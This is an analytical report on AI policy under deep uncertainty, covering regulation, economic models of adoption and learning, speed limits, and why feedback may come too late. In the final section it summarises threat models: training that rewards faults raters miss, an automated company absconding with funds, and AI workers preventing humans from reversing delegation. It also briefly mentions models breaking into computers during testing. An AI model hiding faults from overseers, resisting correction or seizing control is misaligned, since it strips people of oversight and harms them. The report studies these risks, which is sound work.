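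One proposal lists 15 goals for such policies. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, keep a register of the most capable models, and protect whistleblowers. Developers would document their models' intended uses, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. They would also assess the risks, have independent experts do the same, monitor models after release, report serious incidents and label AI-generated content. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could compare companies' documents, which would make it hard for a company to hide that it had done much less than its competitors to prevent harm.

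Casper and colleagues disagree with Bommasani and colleagues' *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) less than their criticism of it suggests. They object partly because five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. But the article demanded strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies and, like them, it favoured a registry, testing and incident reports. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether governments should compel companies to take part. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of the extra paperwork negligible, which is reasonable for a company that spends billions of dollars on AI. The cost to governments may be larger, because the reports are of little use unless the government has enough experts to read them.

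### What current laws require

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven governments with their list of 15 goals. The European Union had fully met nine and partly met five. The United States had fully met only one, by setting up an AI institute. No government had given courts the power to compare companies' documents. California and New York have since passed laws that fill some of the American gaps.

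The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Whistleblowers are protected if they report a breach of the Act, but generally not if they report a danger that breaks no EU law. As Winter and Bullock note, most leading developers are American, which limits what European officials can learn about the most advanced models.

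California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require an independent audit or let the state order a developer to withdraw a model. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks, so an engineer in another department who discovered a problem might have to rely on more general laws.

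New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It therefore goes further than California's law on auditing, but a company could ignore it without breaking any law.

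If a model proved severely dangerous, the EU could order its developer to withdraw it from the European market. California and New York would probably hear about any serious incident, but their AI laws would not let them stop the developer. The two states have part of the monitoring described in the regret example and almost none of the emergency powers.

### Who chooses the futures

Robust planners try not to rely on probabilities, but they still have to decide which futures to consider. Suppose the regret table included a fourth future, in which a hostile dictatorship overtakes every country that halted AI development. A halt loses 100 in this future and the other policies lose 20. The halt's largest regret rises to 80, and monitoring comes out best even if the emergency powers work badly. Leaving this future out amounts to judging it too unlikely to matter, while including it gives it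 as much influence as each of the other three, however unlikely it is.

Analysts have to choose which scenarios to consider because there are too many to include them all. The research group Convergence Analysis describes a study that listed 14 uncertain features of AI's future, such as who would lead its development and how quickly its abilities would grow. The possible values of these features could combine in more than 15 million ways. The researchers used a survey of experts' forecasts to narrow these combinations to four scenarios, so the result was only as reliable as the forecasts. Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others. If so, planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

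Lempert and colleagues can reply that their method at least makes such judgements visible. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied this and 16 other assumptions, and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money over a very wide range of them. Assuming almost any other level of compensation would have reversed the official conclusion. Congress could then debate whether future politicians would refuse to help, which was an easier question than when terrorists would strike.

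The method also needs less precise probabilities. In the regret example, officials only need to agree that the chance of severe risk is between 5% and 73%. But this does not help people whose estimates fall outside the range, and AI experts and superforecasters often disagree by a factor of ten or more. Someone who puts the chance of severe risk at 1% has little reason to pay for monitoring, and someone who puts it at 90% will want a halt.

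### When preparation becomes delay

A government that keeps its options open can always say that the next report will make the decision easier, but waiting is valuable only while the government can still act on what it learns. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might no longer be enough once very powerful AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They suggest rules that take effect automatically when a specified condition occurs, but they do not define a point at which governments would have to act.

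Signposts of this kind make it harder to put off a decision, because the change of course happens unless someone acts to stop it. Xavier proposes that certain abilities or patterns of incidents should automatically trigger tighter access, independent review or suspension, and that public bodies should review their rules every three or six months. The California water agency could check its signpost every five years because rainfall and population change slowly. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow more than 30,000-fold in five years, but only about 2.8-fold in six months. Legislators would still have to pass the automatic rules before anyone needed them.

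Supporters of precaution might object that developers can build dangerous systems while governments are still hiring staff. Winter and Bullock replied in April 2026 that people who want stricter rules should support their measures anyway, because an international ban on frontier AI had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. By the end of November, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for limits on how capable AI could become without better safeguards, but Trump had rejected a slowdown, so strict federal limits still seemed unlikely soon. Winter and Bullock's measures would also help enforce such limits, since a regulator cannot hold developers to a capability threshold without inspectors and reliable tests.

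### Who would hold the emergency powers

Officials can also misuse the powers that make a policy robust. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their plan for this reason, even though such powers had long been central to work on catastrophic AI risk. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation. The government took or threatened measures such as excluding the company from military supply chains and forcing it to modify a model. A government might need the same measures to contain a dangerous AI system.

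Winter and Bullock prefer measures that help a government protect people without greatly increasing its ability to threaten them. For example, a government that gets better at testing models gains little power over its opponents. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders, and having elected politicians supervise the agencies. This supervision would be a weak safeguard if the politicians themselves were abusing the powers, as Winter and Bullock's own example suggests.

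Leaving out emergency powers makes abuse less likely, but it also makes the plan less robust. Officials who discovered a severe danger might have to ask the developer to stop or wait for the legislature to act. In the regret example, a halt would have the smaller regret if the lack of emergency powers raised the loss in the severe case above 60. Legislators could instead grant a narrow power, such as letting a regulator suspend one named model for 30 days if it gave a court written evidence of the danger. Only the court could extend the order. That would limit the damage a dishonest official could do, although 30 days might be too short to make a dangerous system safe. A halt would also carry a risk of abuse, because a government would need much broader powers to find and stop everyone still developing AI.

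## Whether to learn by using AI or by waiting

A government that delays a decision about AI needs to know where new evidence will come from. It could learn by waiting, which means finding out about harms as time and research go on, without expanding use, or learn by doing, which means developing or using the technology to find out. A laboratory can discover that a model helps people write computer viruses before anyone buys it, but nobody can measure how ten years with an AI tutor affects pupils until some pupils have used one for that long. Economists who have modelled this choice give opposite advice, mainly because they make different assumptions about which kind of learning is possible.

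### When time reveals the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. If it is harmful, this becomes known at a random time that does not depend on how many sectors use it. Some sectors that have already switched then cannot switch back. For example, secondary schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

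Let μ be the probability that the technology is harmful, and λ the yearly rate at which the harm would come to light if it existed. As long as nothing happens, μ changes at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Each year without visible harm is only weak evidence of safety. In the paper's numerical example, the probability that a technology is harmful (μ) starts at 20%. If it is harmful, the harm appears at a rate (λ) of 5% a year, so it would take 20 years on average to appear. One year without visible harm lowers μ to about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%.

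In the simple case where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is society's discount rate. D is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The left side is what the sector gains now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance of being trapped with a harmful technology, and the bracket is the resulting loss, which is all future output from the old technology plus any damage beyond the new technology's own output.

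Adoption should be gradual because D varies between sectors. As μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one, switching becomes worthwhile first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In the numerical example, if every sector switched at once and a disaster followed, half would be unable to switch back. Adoption speeds up later, once society is fairly sure that there will be no disaster.

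The example has the old technology growing by 2% a year, a discount rate of 4%, and damage of one to five times output. Putting these values into the rule gives roughly the following results:

| Quiet years | Probability of harm | Sectors using a technology that grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using a technology that grows 3.8% a year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
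| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Society should start using the faster-growing technology earlier, because it becomes clearly better than the old one sooner. But from about year 22 onwards, society should use it less than the slower-growing one, because the damage from a technology that improves faster also grows faster. Suppose a trapped sector suffers a net loss of 2 in the first year, and society discounts the future at 4% a year. If the loss grows by 2.6% a year, the present value of all the losses is 2/0.014, or about 143. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the present value is 2/0.002, or 1,000. The benefits of a safe technology also grow faster, but they continue indefinitely, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

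This result holds only if damage increases with ability and exceeds the benefits. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since a more capable model can break into better-defended systems. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) also covers damage of a fixed size, in which case faster growth justifies faster adoption. The same is true in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits.

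The timetable is less reliable than the argument for going gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology is no better than the old one at the start, so early adopters gain nothing at first. Their article does not try a different starting point. Under the same rule, if a technology growing by 2.6% a year were 50% more productive from the start, about 12% of sectors should switch immediately and all of them by year 29, instead of year 43. The starting probability of 20% is also rough. They got it by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms.

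### When only use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts the logic of this model but doubts that people can discover most harms without using AI. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work by its publisher, the journal Economic Policy, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples. If only use reveals such harms, a government that waits learns nothing about them. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) concludes that the need to learn through use generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

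In his model, a government chooses in each of two periods how widely people will use AI, from not at all (0) to fully (1). Full use brings a benefit b per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage d. The government does not see the damage directly during the first period. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the level of use in the first, so 30% use gives a 30% chance of discovery. The government weights second-period results by δ.

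Take b = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.9. A government that could learn nothing should adopt AI only if the probability of harm, μ, is below b/d, or 20%. If it can reverse adoption, full use in the first period tells it whether AI is harmful, and it can withdraw AI if necessary. The expected total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

which is at least zero if

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/5.9, or about 32%.

At μ = 25%, for example, the government expects to lose 0.25 in the first period but has a 75% chance of a safe second period worth 0.9, so it expects to gain 0.425 overall. It should therefore adopt AI fully, even though it considers AI too dangerous to adopt permanently on present evidence. In Gans's 2024 draft of the article, the limit has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise it to 46%, but the draft's own expression for the total gives a plus sign.

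Now suppose the government cannot reverse any of its first-period adoption, x. If it expands to full use whenever it finds no harm, the expected total is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first part is what the government would expect without learning anything. The second is what learning adds. The government has a probability μx of discovering harm, and the discovery spares it a net loss of d − b on the share of use, 1 − x, that it has not yet adopted. Adopting more makes discovery likelier but leaves less to save. The best choice is

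x = ½ + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)).

At μ = 15%, this is ½ + 0.25/1.08, or about 73%. (The draft misprints this formula too, and the misprinted version would give full adoption.) The expected total is 0.514, compared with 0.475 for adopting fully at once. Full adoption is best only if μ is below about 12%. A government that puts μ between 20% and 23% should still adopt AI at 40% to 50% of its full scale, purely to learn. Above 23%, it should not adopt AI at all.

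Gans's model also includes learning by waiting, which he calls "lab learning". The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best level of first-period adoption, compared with no learning. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt at least as fast | Optimists slow down, some pessimists speed up |
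| By waiting | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists do not change |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to adopt AI slowly therefore holds only if adoption is irreversible and people can learn by waiting. Gans's advice to speed up is strongest when adoption is reversible, and he also recommends caution to an optimist facing an irreversible choice.

### How good the laboratory has to be

Gans considers it difficult to say in general which way of learning is better, but his numbers can be used to work out what the answer depends on. Keep μ at 25% and suppose that research during a pause would find harm, if it exists, with probability s. If the research finds nothing, the government adopts AI in the second period and expects to gain

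(1 − μ)b − μ(1 − s)(d − b) = s − 0.25,

which is worth 0.9 × (s − 0.25) in advance. A full trial with reversible adoption is worth 0.425. Waiting is therefore better if the research has more than about a 72% chance of finding the harm. If adoption is irreversible, a trial isn't worthwhile at this level of risk, so waiting is better as long as the chance exceeds 25%.

For some AI harms, a 72% chance may be realistic. Before any customer had used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that it could take over a well-protected computer. The Hugging Face break-in also happened during testing, although it was learning by doing for the company whose systems the agents attacked. Gans points out that laboratory results carry over when the process being studied works the same way outside the laboratory, as with many medicines and building materials. They carry over less well when people change their behaviour in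 response. For example, generative AI might demotivate pupils by making their work harder to assess, but it might also give them personal tutoring. A short experiment could detect the first effect and miss the second.

### Harm that appears after the trial

In Gans's model, full use always reveals harm before the second period. The following extension, which is not his, drops that assumption. Suppose the government adopts AI fully and reversibly in the first period, but harm shows by the end of it only with probability s. At μ = 25%, the expected total is

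−0.25 + 0.9 × (s − 0.25),

which is positive only if s is at least 53%. At μ = 30%, s would have to be at least 88%.

The length of the trial then matters as much as its size. If a harm has the same chance of appearing each month until it does, a one-year trial has at least a 53% chance of revealing it only if the harm takes 16 months or less to appear on average. For a harm that takes five years on average, such as a gradual loss of reasoning skills, the chance is about 18%. A trial that revealed no harm would then lower μ only from 25% to 21%, still above the 20% at which permanent use becomes worthwhile, so the government would have accepted the first-period risk without learning enough to change its decision.

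### Small trials

Gans's assumption that 10% use gives only a 10% chance of discovering a harm makes small trials seem less useful. The assumption suits a harm that could begin anywhere and happens only once, but it is too pessimistic for common harms that researchers can measure. If AI tutors lowered most pupils' test scores, a careful trial in 100 schools would probably show it, and adding 10,000 more would reveal little extra.

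Suppose a trial at 10% of full scale had a 90% chance of revealing harm. With μ at 25% and reversible adoption, the government would expect to lose 0.025 during the trial and gain 0.585 afterwards, for a total of 0.56, compared with 0.425 from full adoption. If the government could not reverse the trial, the total would still be about 0.48, whereas under Gans's original assumption no irreversible trial is worthwhile at this level of risk. This is a good case for staged release when harms are common and appear quickly. In a 2024 Project Syndicate commentary, Gans recommended more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, along with ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

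Small trials can't reveal harms that arise only when nearly everyone uses AI. If a few law firms replace their junior staff with AI in a trial, those staff can look for work at other firms. But if every firm does so, they may not find work, and the profession may later run short of senior lawyers.

Resilience also changes the calculation. Gans suggests, for example, that libraries could start attaching tamper-proof timestamps to genuine historical records, so that people could later recognise AI forgeries. If such measures reduced d from 5 to 2.5, the highest acceptable probability of harm for reversible adoption would rise from 32% to 56%. Learning would also matter less because a government would have less damage to avoid, so resilience partly substitutes for experiments in the reversible version of the model.

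### Rules for developers who know more than the regulator

Both models assume that everyone has the same information, but a developer usually learns about its technology before the regulator does and may want to continue when society would prefer it to stop. Economists have proposed several rules for this situation. They call most of them "regulatory sandboxes", after the supervised trials that governments run, but the rules differ considerably.

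Acemoglu and Lensman use "sandbox" for a rule that lets low-damage sectors choose their technology freely and bars high-damage sectors from the new one until a set date. A uniform tax can slow adoption, but it cannot change which firms adopt first. Disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the most harmful use could come first. They prove that some sandbox always improves on leaving firms unregulated if firms bear only part of the damage. To set one up, the regulator needs some idea of which sectors could do the most damage.

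In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a regulator who chooses between releasing an AI system immediately and testing it in a sandbox, then uses the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They find that this approach can achieve the best outcome for society, whereas a tax on the harm cannot, because developers disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what they expect. Suppose a developer would owe $5 billion in tax if its system proved harmful. A regulator who puts the chance of harm at 20% would expect the developer to owe $1 billion on average, but a developer who puts it at 1% would expect to owe $50 million and may release the system.

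In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume the regulator knows even less. It doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether the developer will learn anything. They find that the rule that protects society best in the worst case combines a fixed fee for taking part with a hard limit on how far the developer may go.

Below the limit, the rule does not penalize further development, so it does not distort how the developer responds to new information. At any given level of risk, the developer wants more development than society does, so if it becomes worried enough to stop, society would want it to stop too. The hard limit is for cases where the developer keeps going when it should stop.

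Suppose the next stage of development would bring a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, do damage of 5, of which the developer would bear only 2. Society would want to continue if the probability of harm were below 20%, and the developer would continue if it were below 50%. The probability falls from 45% to 30% after three stages without a disaster. The developer is right to become more optimistic, but it continues while the probability is still too high for society. Meanwhile the technology becomes more powerful, so an eventual disaster could do more damage. A tax that rises steadily with development does not reliably prevent this, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under such rules society's losses can be unlimited in the worst case. They think this pattern is natural for harms that come as rare, extreme events, such as an engineered pandemic, because a long quiet period before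 the event makes everyone more confident.

The limit need not be permanent. If the regulator also learns, it should raise or lower the limit as its own view of the danger changes, not merely because the developer has become more confident.

### An adaptive speed limit

Gans considers learning by doing and learning by waiting separately, but both usually happen at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo combine them in *Technology Speed Limits* (June 2026). In their model, a developer learns both by raising the level of its technology and by spending time at a given level. Some facts may emerge only with both, as when a side effect appears only after people have used a powerful enough system for several years. The developer can stop raising the level but cannot lower it, because the knowledge of how to build the technology remains.

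They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level the technology may reach by each date. The regulator sets each cap using the information it has at the time. For example, it might allow a level of 10 this year and plan to allow 15 next year, but keep the cap at 10 if researchers discover a danger in the meantime. To find the right caps, the regulator works out how it would develop the technology itself, given what it knows now and the chance of learning more later.

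Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule in a broad class, which includes taxes, subsidies and fixed limits, gives society a better guarantee in the worst case. In that case, the developer knows nothing that the regulator does not, so the regulator cannot do better than control development directly. If the developer does know more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. Because it gains more than society from a good technology, or suffers less from a bad one, society also benefits when it chooses to slow down. The limit therefore does at least as well as direct control, and sometimes better.

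The guarantee depends on how much the regulator knows. A regulator that knows little might set the limit too high and allow a disaster, or set it too low and delay a useful technology for years. Better tests and reports from companies would help it avoid both mistakes, so Winter and Bullock's information-gathering measures would be useful here too.

The speed limit is also "time-consistent", meaning that the regulator would never later prefer to replace it with a rule that is at least as good in every case and better in some. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule among those that offer the best guarantee against uncertainty about both the developer's learning and its motives. Time consistency matters because a developer that expects a regulator to abandon a rule might rush ahead or hold back to influence what replaces it. But the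 proof assumes that the regulator pursues society's interest, so it doesn't show that a regulator would keep the limit under pressure from industry.

Going slowly can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a harmful technology can become beneficial as researchers find remedies or governments build institutions. They assume that the harms of more advanced technology are no easier to fix. The adaptive speed limit keeps both advantages in this version, though the best caps change.

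### Prior probabilities and measurement

The models of Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Koh and Sanguanmoo all start with a probability that the technology is harmful, but people facing deep uncertainty cannot agree on that probability. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rules are robust to ignorance about what developers will learn, but their model still assumes that the regulator and the developer start with the same probability.

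The model's advice can reverse depending on the initial estimate of the probability of harm. If the possible damage in Gans's model with irreversible adoption is 100 times the benefit instead of five times, a government that puts the probability of harm at 0.38% should adopt AI fully, while one that puts it at 3% should not adopt it at all. These were the median estimates that superforecasters and AI experts, respectively, gave for human extinction from AI by 2100. Extinction does not fit the model, since nobody would be left to learn from it in the second period, but a disagreement this large about any other severe harm would leave the government without clear advice.

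Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator must also be able to measure the level of technology and enforce a limit on it, but there is no agreed way to measure AI's level. A limit on computing power would still let models become more capable as developers found more efficient methods. A limit on the length of task a model can complete would track ability more closely, but METR's tests are unreliable above 16 hours. If inspectors could measure a model's level only to within 30%, a regulator that wanted to be sure of keeping it below 100 would have to set the limit at a measured level of about 70. It would then sometimes stop models that were well short of 100.

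### What rivalry would change

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single developer, and Gans models a government that decides for everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest to modeling competition, with firms that each bear only part of the damage they cause. In their illustration, a firm bears 2 of the possible damage of 4 in its sector. If the technology grows by 2.6% a year, the firm switches in about year 29 under the adoption rule, while society would want it to wait until about year 40. But the firms don't race one another, since none gains by switching before a competitor.

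A race between developers would weaken the case for leaving them free below a limit. That freedom works because a developer that learns something alarming will stop. As with voluntary pauses, a developer has much less reason to stop if a rival is close behind. The regulator could no longer treat a developer's decision to continue as a sign that it had found nothing serious. It would have to rely on the limit alone, and apply it to every developer.

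Rivalry could also make adoption harder to reverse. In Gans's example with μ at 25%, a full trial is worth 0.425 if the government can withdraw AI completely. But people might come to depend on AI during the trial, and foreign companies might keep supplying some of them after a ban. If more than about 47% of use continued, the trial would do more harm than good on average. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of all sectors cannot switch back, which would be just enough to make the trial a bad choice.

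Competition might slow some kinds of learning as well. When a developer finds a fault by trying out its model, its rivals can learn from the discovery without running the trial themselves, so each has a reason to let another go first. On the other hand, if several developers offered different designs, people could switch if one proved harmful. Gans recommends public funding for a variety of designs, because companies tend to concentrate on whichever one is ahead.

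## When feedback comes too late to correct an error

Gans's case for learning by doing depends on people discovering a harm while they can still stop it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) tries to identify when that isn't possible. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and repeat until it works. Wentworth thinks people will probably survive powerful AI if its developers can work this way, so he argues that anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where they can't.

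### How trial and error fails

A technology's harms may appear only after its use has spread, as Collingridge warned. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly damaged people's brains. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal this damage, and the public's use of leaded petrol was in effect that test.

People may also hide problems instead of fixing them. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers learn to write software that fails without sending a message. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer knows what to fix. Wentworth thinks developers make the same mistake when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This training removes the faults that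 raters notice and can favour the ones they overlook, even if the model is not clever enough to deceive anyone. His claim is strongest where most raters overlook the same faults, because if each rater missed different ones, training would still discourage most of them.

Organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems. Wentworth argues that humanity has survived this only because it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology.

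Testers may not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for their garage. It works, and they publish the plans without asking whether anyone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The system would have told them if they had asked, but no amount of testing the generator as a power supply would have prompted them to ask.

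Even an adviser who raised the question might not help. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. If one AI adviser said the powder would explode and another said the enemy was performing a ritual to see distant places, the lord would not know enough to judge between them. He could make some powder himself, but only by following instructions he did not understand from an adviser he had no reason to trust.

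The first serious failure may be final, as advocates of precaution argue. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, suggests why smaller failures might not give enough warning. He imagines a world that relies on automated companies, police forces and armies. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company runs off with its customers' money. If people deal with small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to adopt a thorough solution. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes many systems fail at once, and society depends on them too heavily to recover. This scenario includes the early warning signs that Kapoor and Narayanan expect, but people learn too little from them.

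Sometimes nobody can measure the goal. Christiano contrasts persuading a voter to support a candidate with helping him decide whether he should. A campaign can try 100 messages and see which wins the most votes, but it can't use trial and error to find out which choice would lead to the kind of society the voter wants. People therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable substitutes for what they care about. A police force can reduce reported crime either by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them.

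Christiano expects AI to make this problem worse because it can search through huge numbers of ways to improve a figure. He thinks people will notice and replace faulty proxies for a while, but will need AI to do this as society becomes more complex. In his view, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

### Losing the power to correct

Even people who see an error may have lost the power to correct it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them for work, money and cooperation. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is equivalent to about 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did most of this work, people could still vote, strike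 and boycott companies, but they would have much less influence.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens' work. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and its citizens take less part in politics. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might have as little reason to listen to voters.

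Using one institution to correct another may move the problem elsewhere. Suppose the government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs. These people would have an income again, but they would depend on the government just as it stopped depending on them. Competition would also discourage companies from insisting that humans make decisions, since those that did might lose business to those that didn't. The economy could grow quickly throughout, so people would get little warning from the usual statistics.

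On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described how delegation to AI could become permanent. Once people had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other workforce, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the decision.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, which could slow or reverse the decline. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail. Jedlička's objection is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence without a struggle. It is weaker against the claim that they could not regain it later, because a strike achieves little once the employer can replace everyone. Resistance would have to come while institutions still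 needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

To help people notice in time, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI systems. These figures are proxies too, and companies might disguise AI decisions by having a manager sign them.

### The mathematics of delay

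Delay can defeat correction even when everyone knows what to measure and has the power to act. Let x be the size of a problem that grows at rate g if nobody intervenes. Officials reduce it at a rate of k times its reported size, but their reports are τ months old:

dx/dt = gx(t) − kx(t − τ).

Officials succeed if x settles at zero. N. D. Hayes proved in 1950 when this happens, and Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, gives another proof. In the notation used here, officials succeed only if

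gτ < 1 and g < k < R(gτ)/τ,

where R(gτ) = θ/sin θ, and θ is the angle between 0 and π radians for which θ cot θ = gτ.

The lower limit on k exists because officials have to reduce the problem faster than it grows. The upper limit exists because feedback is delayed. Officials who respond too strongly keep correcting after the problem has gone, because they learn of this late, and then correct too far in the other direction, so the swings get larger. When gτ reaches 1, the two limits meet and no strength of correction works.

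If the problem doubles every d months, g equals ln 2/d. The delay must then be less than d/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times, during which the problem would grow about 2.7-fold. For a problem that doubles every four months, the limit is about 5.8 months:

| Age of the reports | Growth in that time if nobody acts | Monthly rate of correction that works, as a share of the reported size |
|---:|---:|---:|
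| 1 month | 1.2 times | 17% to 146% |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 17% to 42% |
| 5 months | 2.4 times | 17% to 21% |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | none |

With five-month-old reports, officials would have to choose almost exactly the right strength, although they would probably not know the growth rate that precisely.

Overcorrection can cause trouble even if the problem does not grow by itself. In that case, according to *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016), the correction rate k multiplied by the delay τ must be below π/2 for the system to be stable. If reports were six months old, officials who corrected by more than about 26% of the problem's reported size per month would cause growing swings.

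The equation is an illustration, not a model of AI. The four-month doubling time is for the length of task that AI can complete. Nobody has shown that any harm from AI grows that fast, and no real problem grows exponentially forever. Officials can also use better rules, such as responding to the trend as well as the latest level, but these have limits too. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a proof that, for a problem with a single growing component, no linear rule with fixed settings can cope with every delay from zero up to a maximum greater than 2/g. In the example, 2/g is about 11.5 months, twice the limit for simple proportional correction.

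Officials could also try to reduce g. The first condition depends only on gτ, so slowing the problem to double every eight months instead of four affects it as much as halving the age of the reports. Slower AI development and faster incident reporting could therefore partly substitute for each other.

### Forecasts as a substitute for feedback

Officials with old reports can use a forecast to estimate the present. If they know g and have a record of every correction u they have made, they can calculate the current size of the problem:

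x(t) = e^(gτ) x(t − τ) − ∫ e^(g(t − s)) u(s) ds, with s running from t − τ to t.

The calculation takes the last reported size, adds the growth since then, and subtracts the effect of the corrections already made. Officials who respond to this estimate instead of the old report can ignore the delay, and any k above g will work. In practice they never know g exactly, and errors build up over time. AISI's estimate of the doubling time of AI's cyber abilities fell from eight months to 4.7 months between November and February. Over four months, those doubling times imply growth by factors of 1.4 and 1.8, a tolerable difference, but over two years they imply factors of eight and 34.

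A government can therefore manage with either good forecasts or prompt reports, but for long-range AI risks it may have neither.

### How well people manage delays

People often do much worse than a good rule would. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman studied a game in which four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. Each week they order from the next business in the chain, and the beer arrives several weeks later. Holding a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and failing to supply one costs $1. Customers order four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week.

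Across the 11 games that Sterman analysed, the average team's costs were $2,028, about ten times the $204 that his benchmark ordering rule would have achieved. Customer orders rose by only four cases a week, but the factories' orders peaked at an average of about 32. Most players paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received, so they kept ordering more. Many later blamed wild swings in customer demand, which had changed only once.

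Berndt Brehmer's *Dynamic decision making* (1992) discusses experiments in which people directed crews against a simulated forest fire. When the experimenters delayed the crews' reports, players lost more forest. Players could have avoided much of the delay by letting the crews act on their own judgement, but they did not do this more often when reports were late. The experiments measure how much harm the delay did, but they can't measure how far players fell short of the best possible score, because that score is unknown.

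In the experiment reported in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), players managed a simulated company's inventory. Diehl and Sterman varied the delay before production changes took effect and how strongly those changes affected later sales. As delays and side effects increased, the players' costs rose further above the lowest achievable. In the hardest versions, many players did worse than a rule that made no active corrections.

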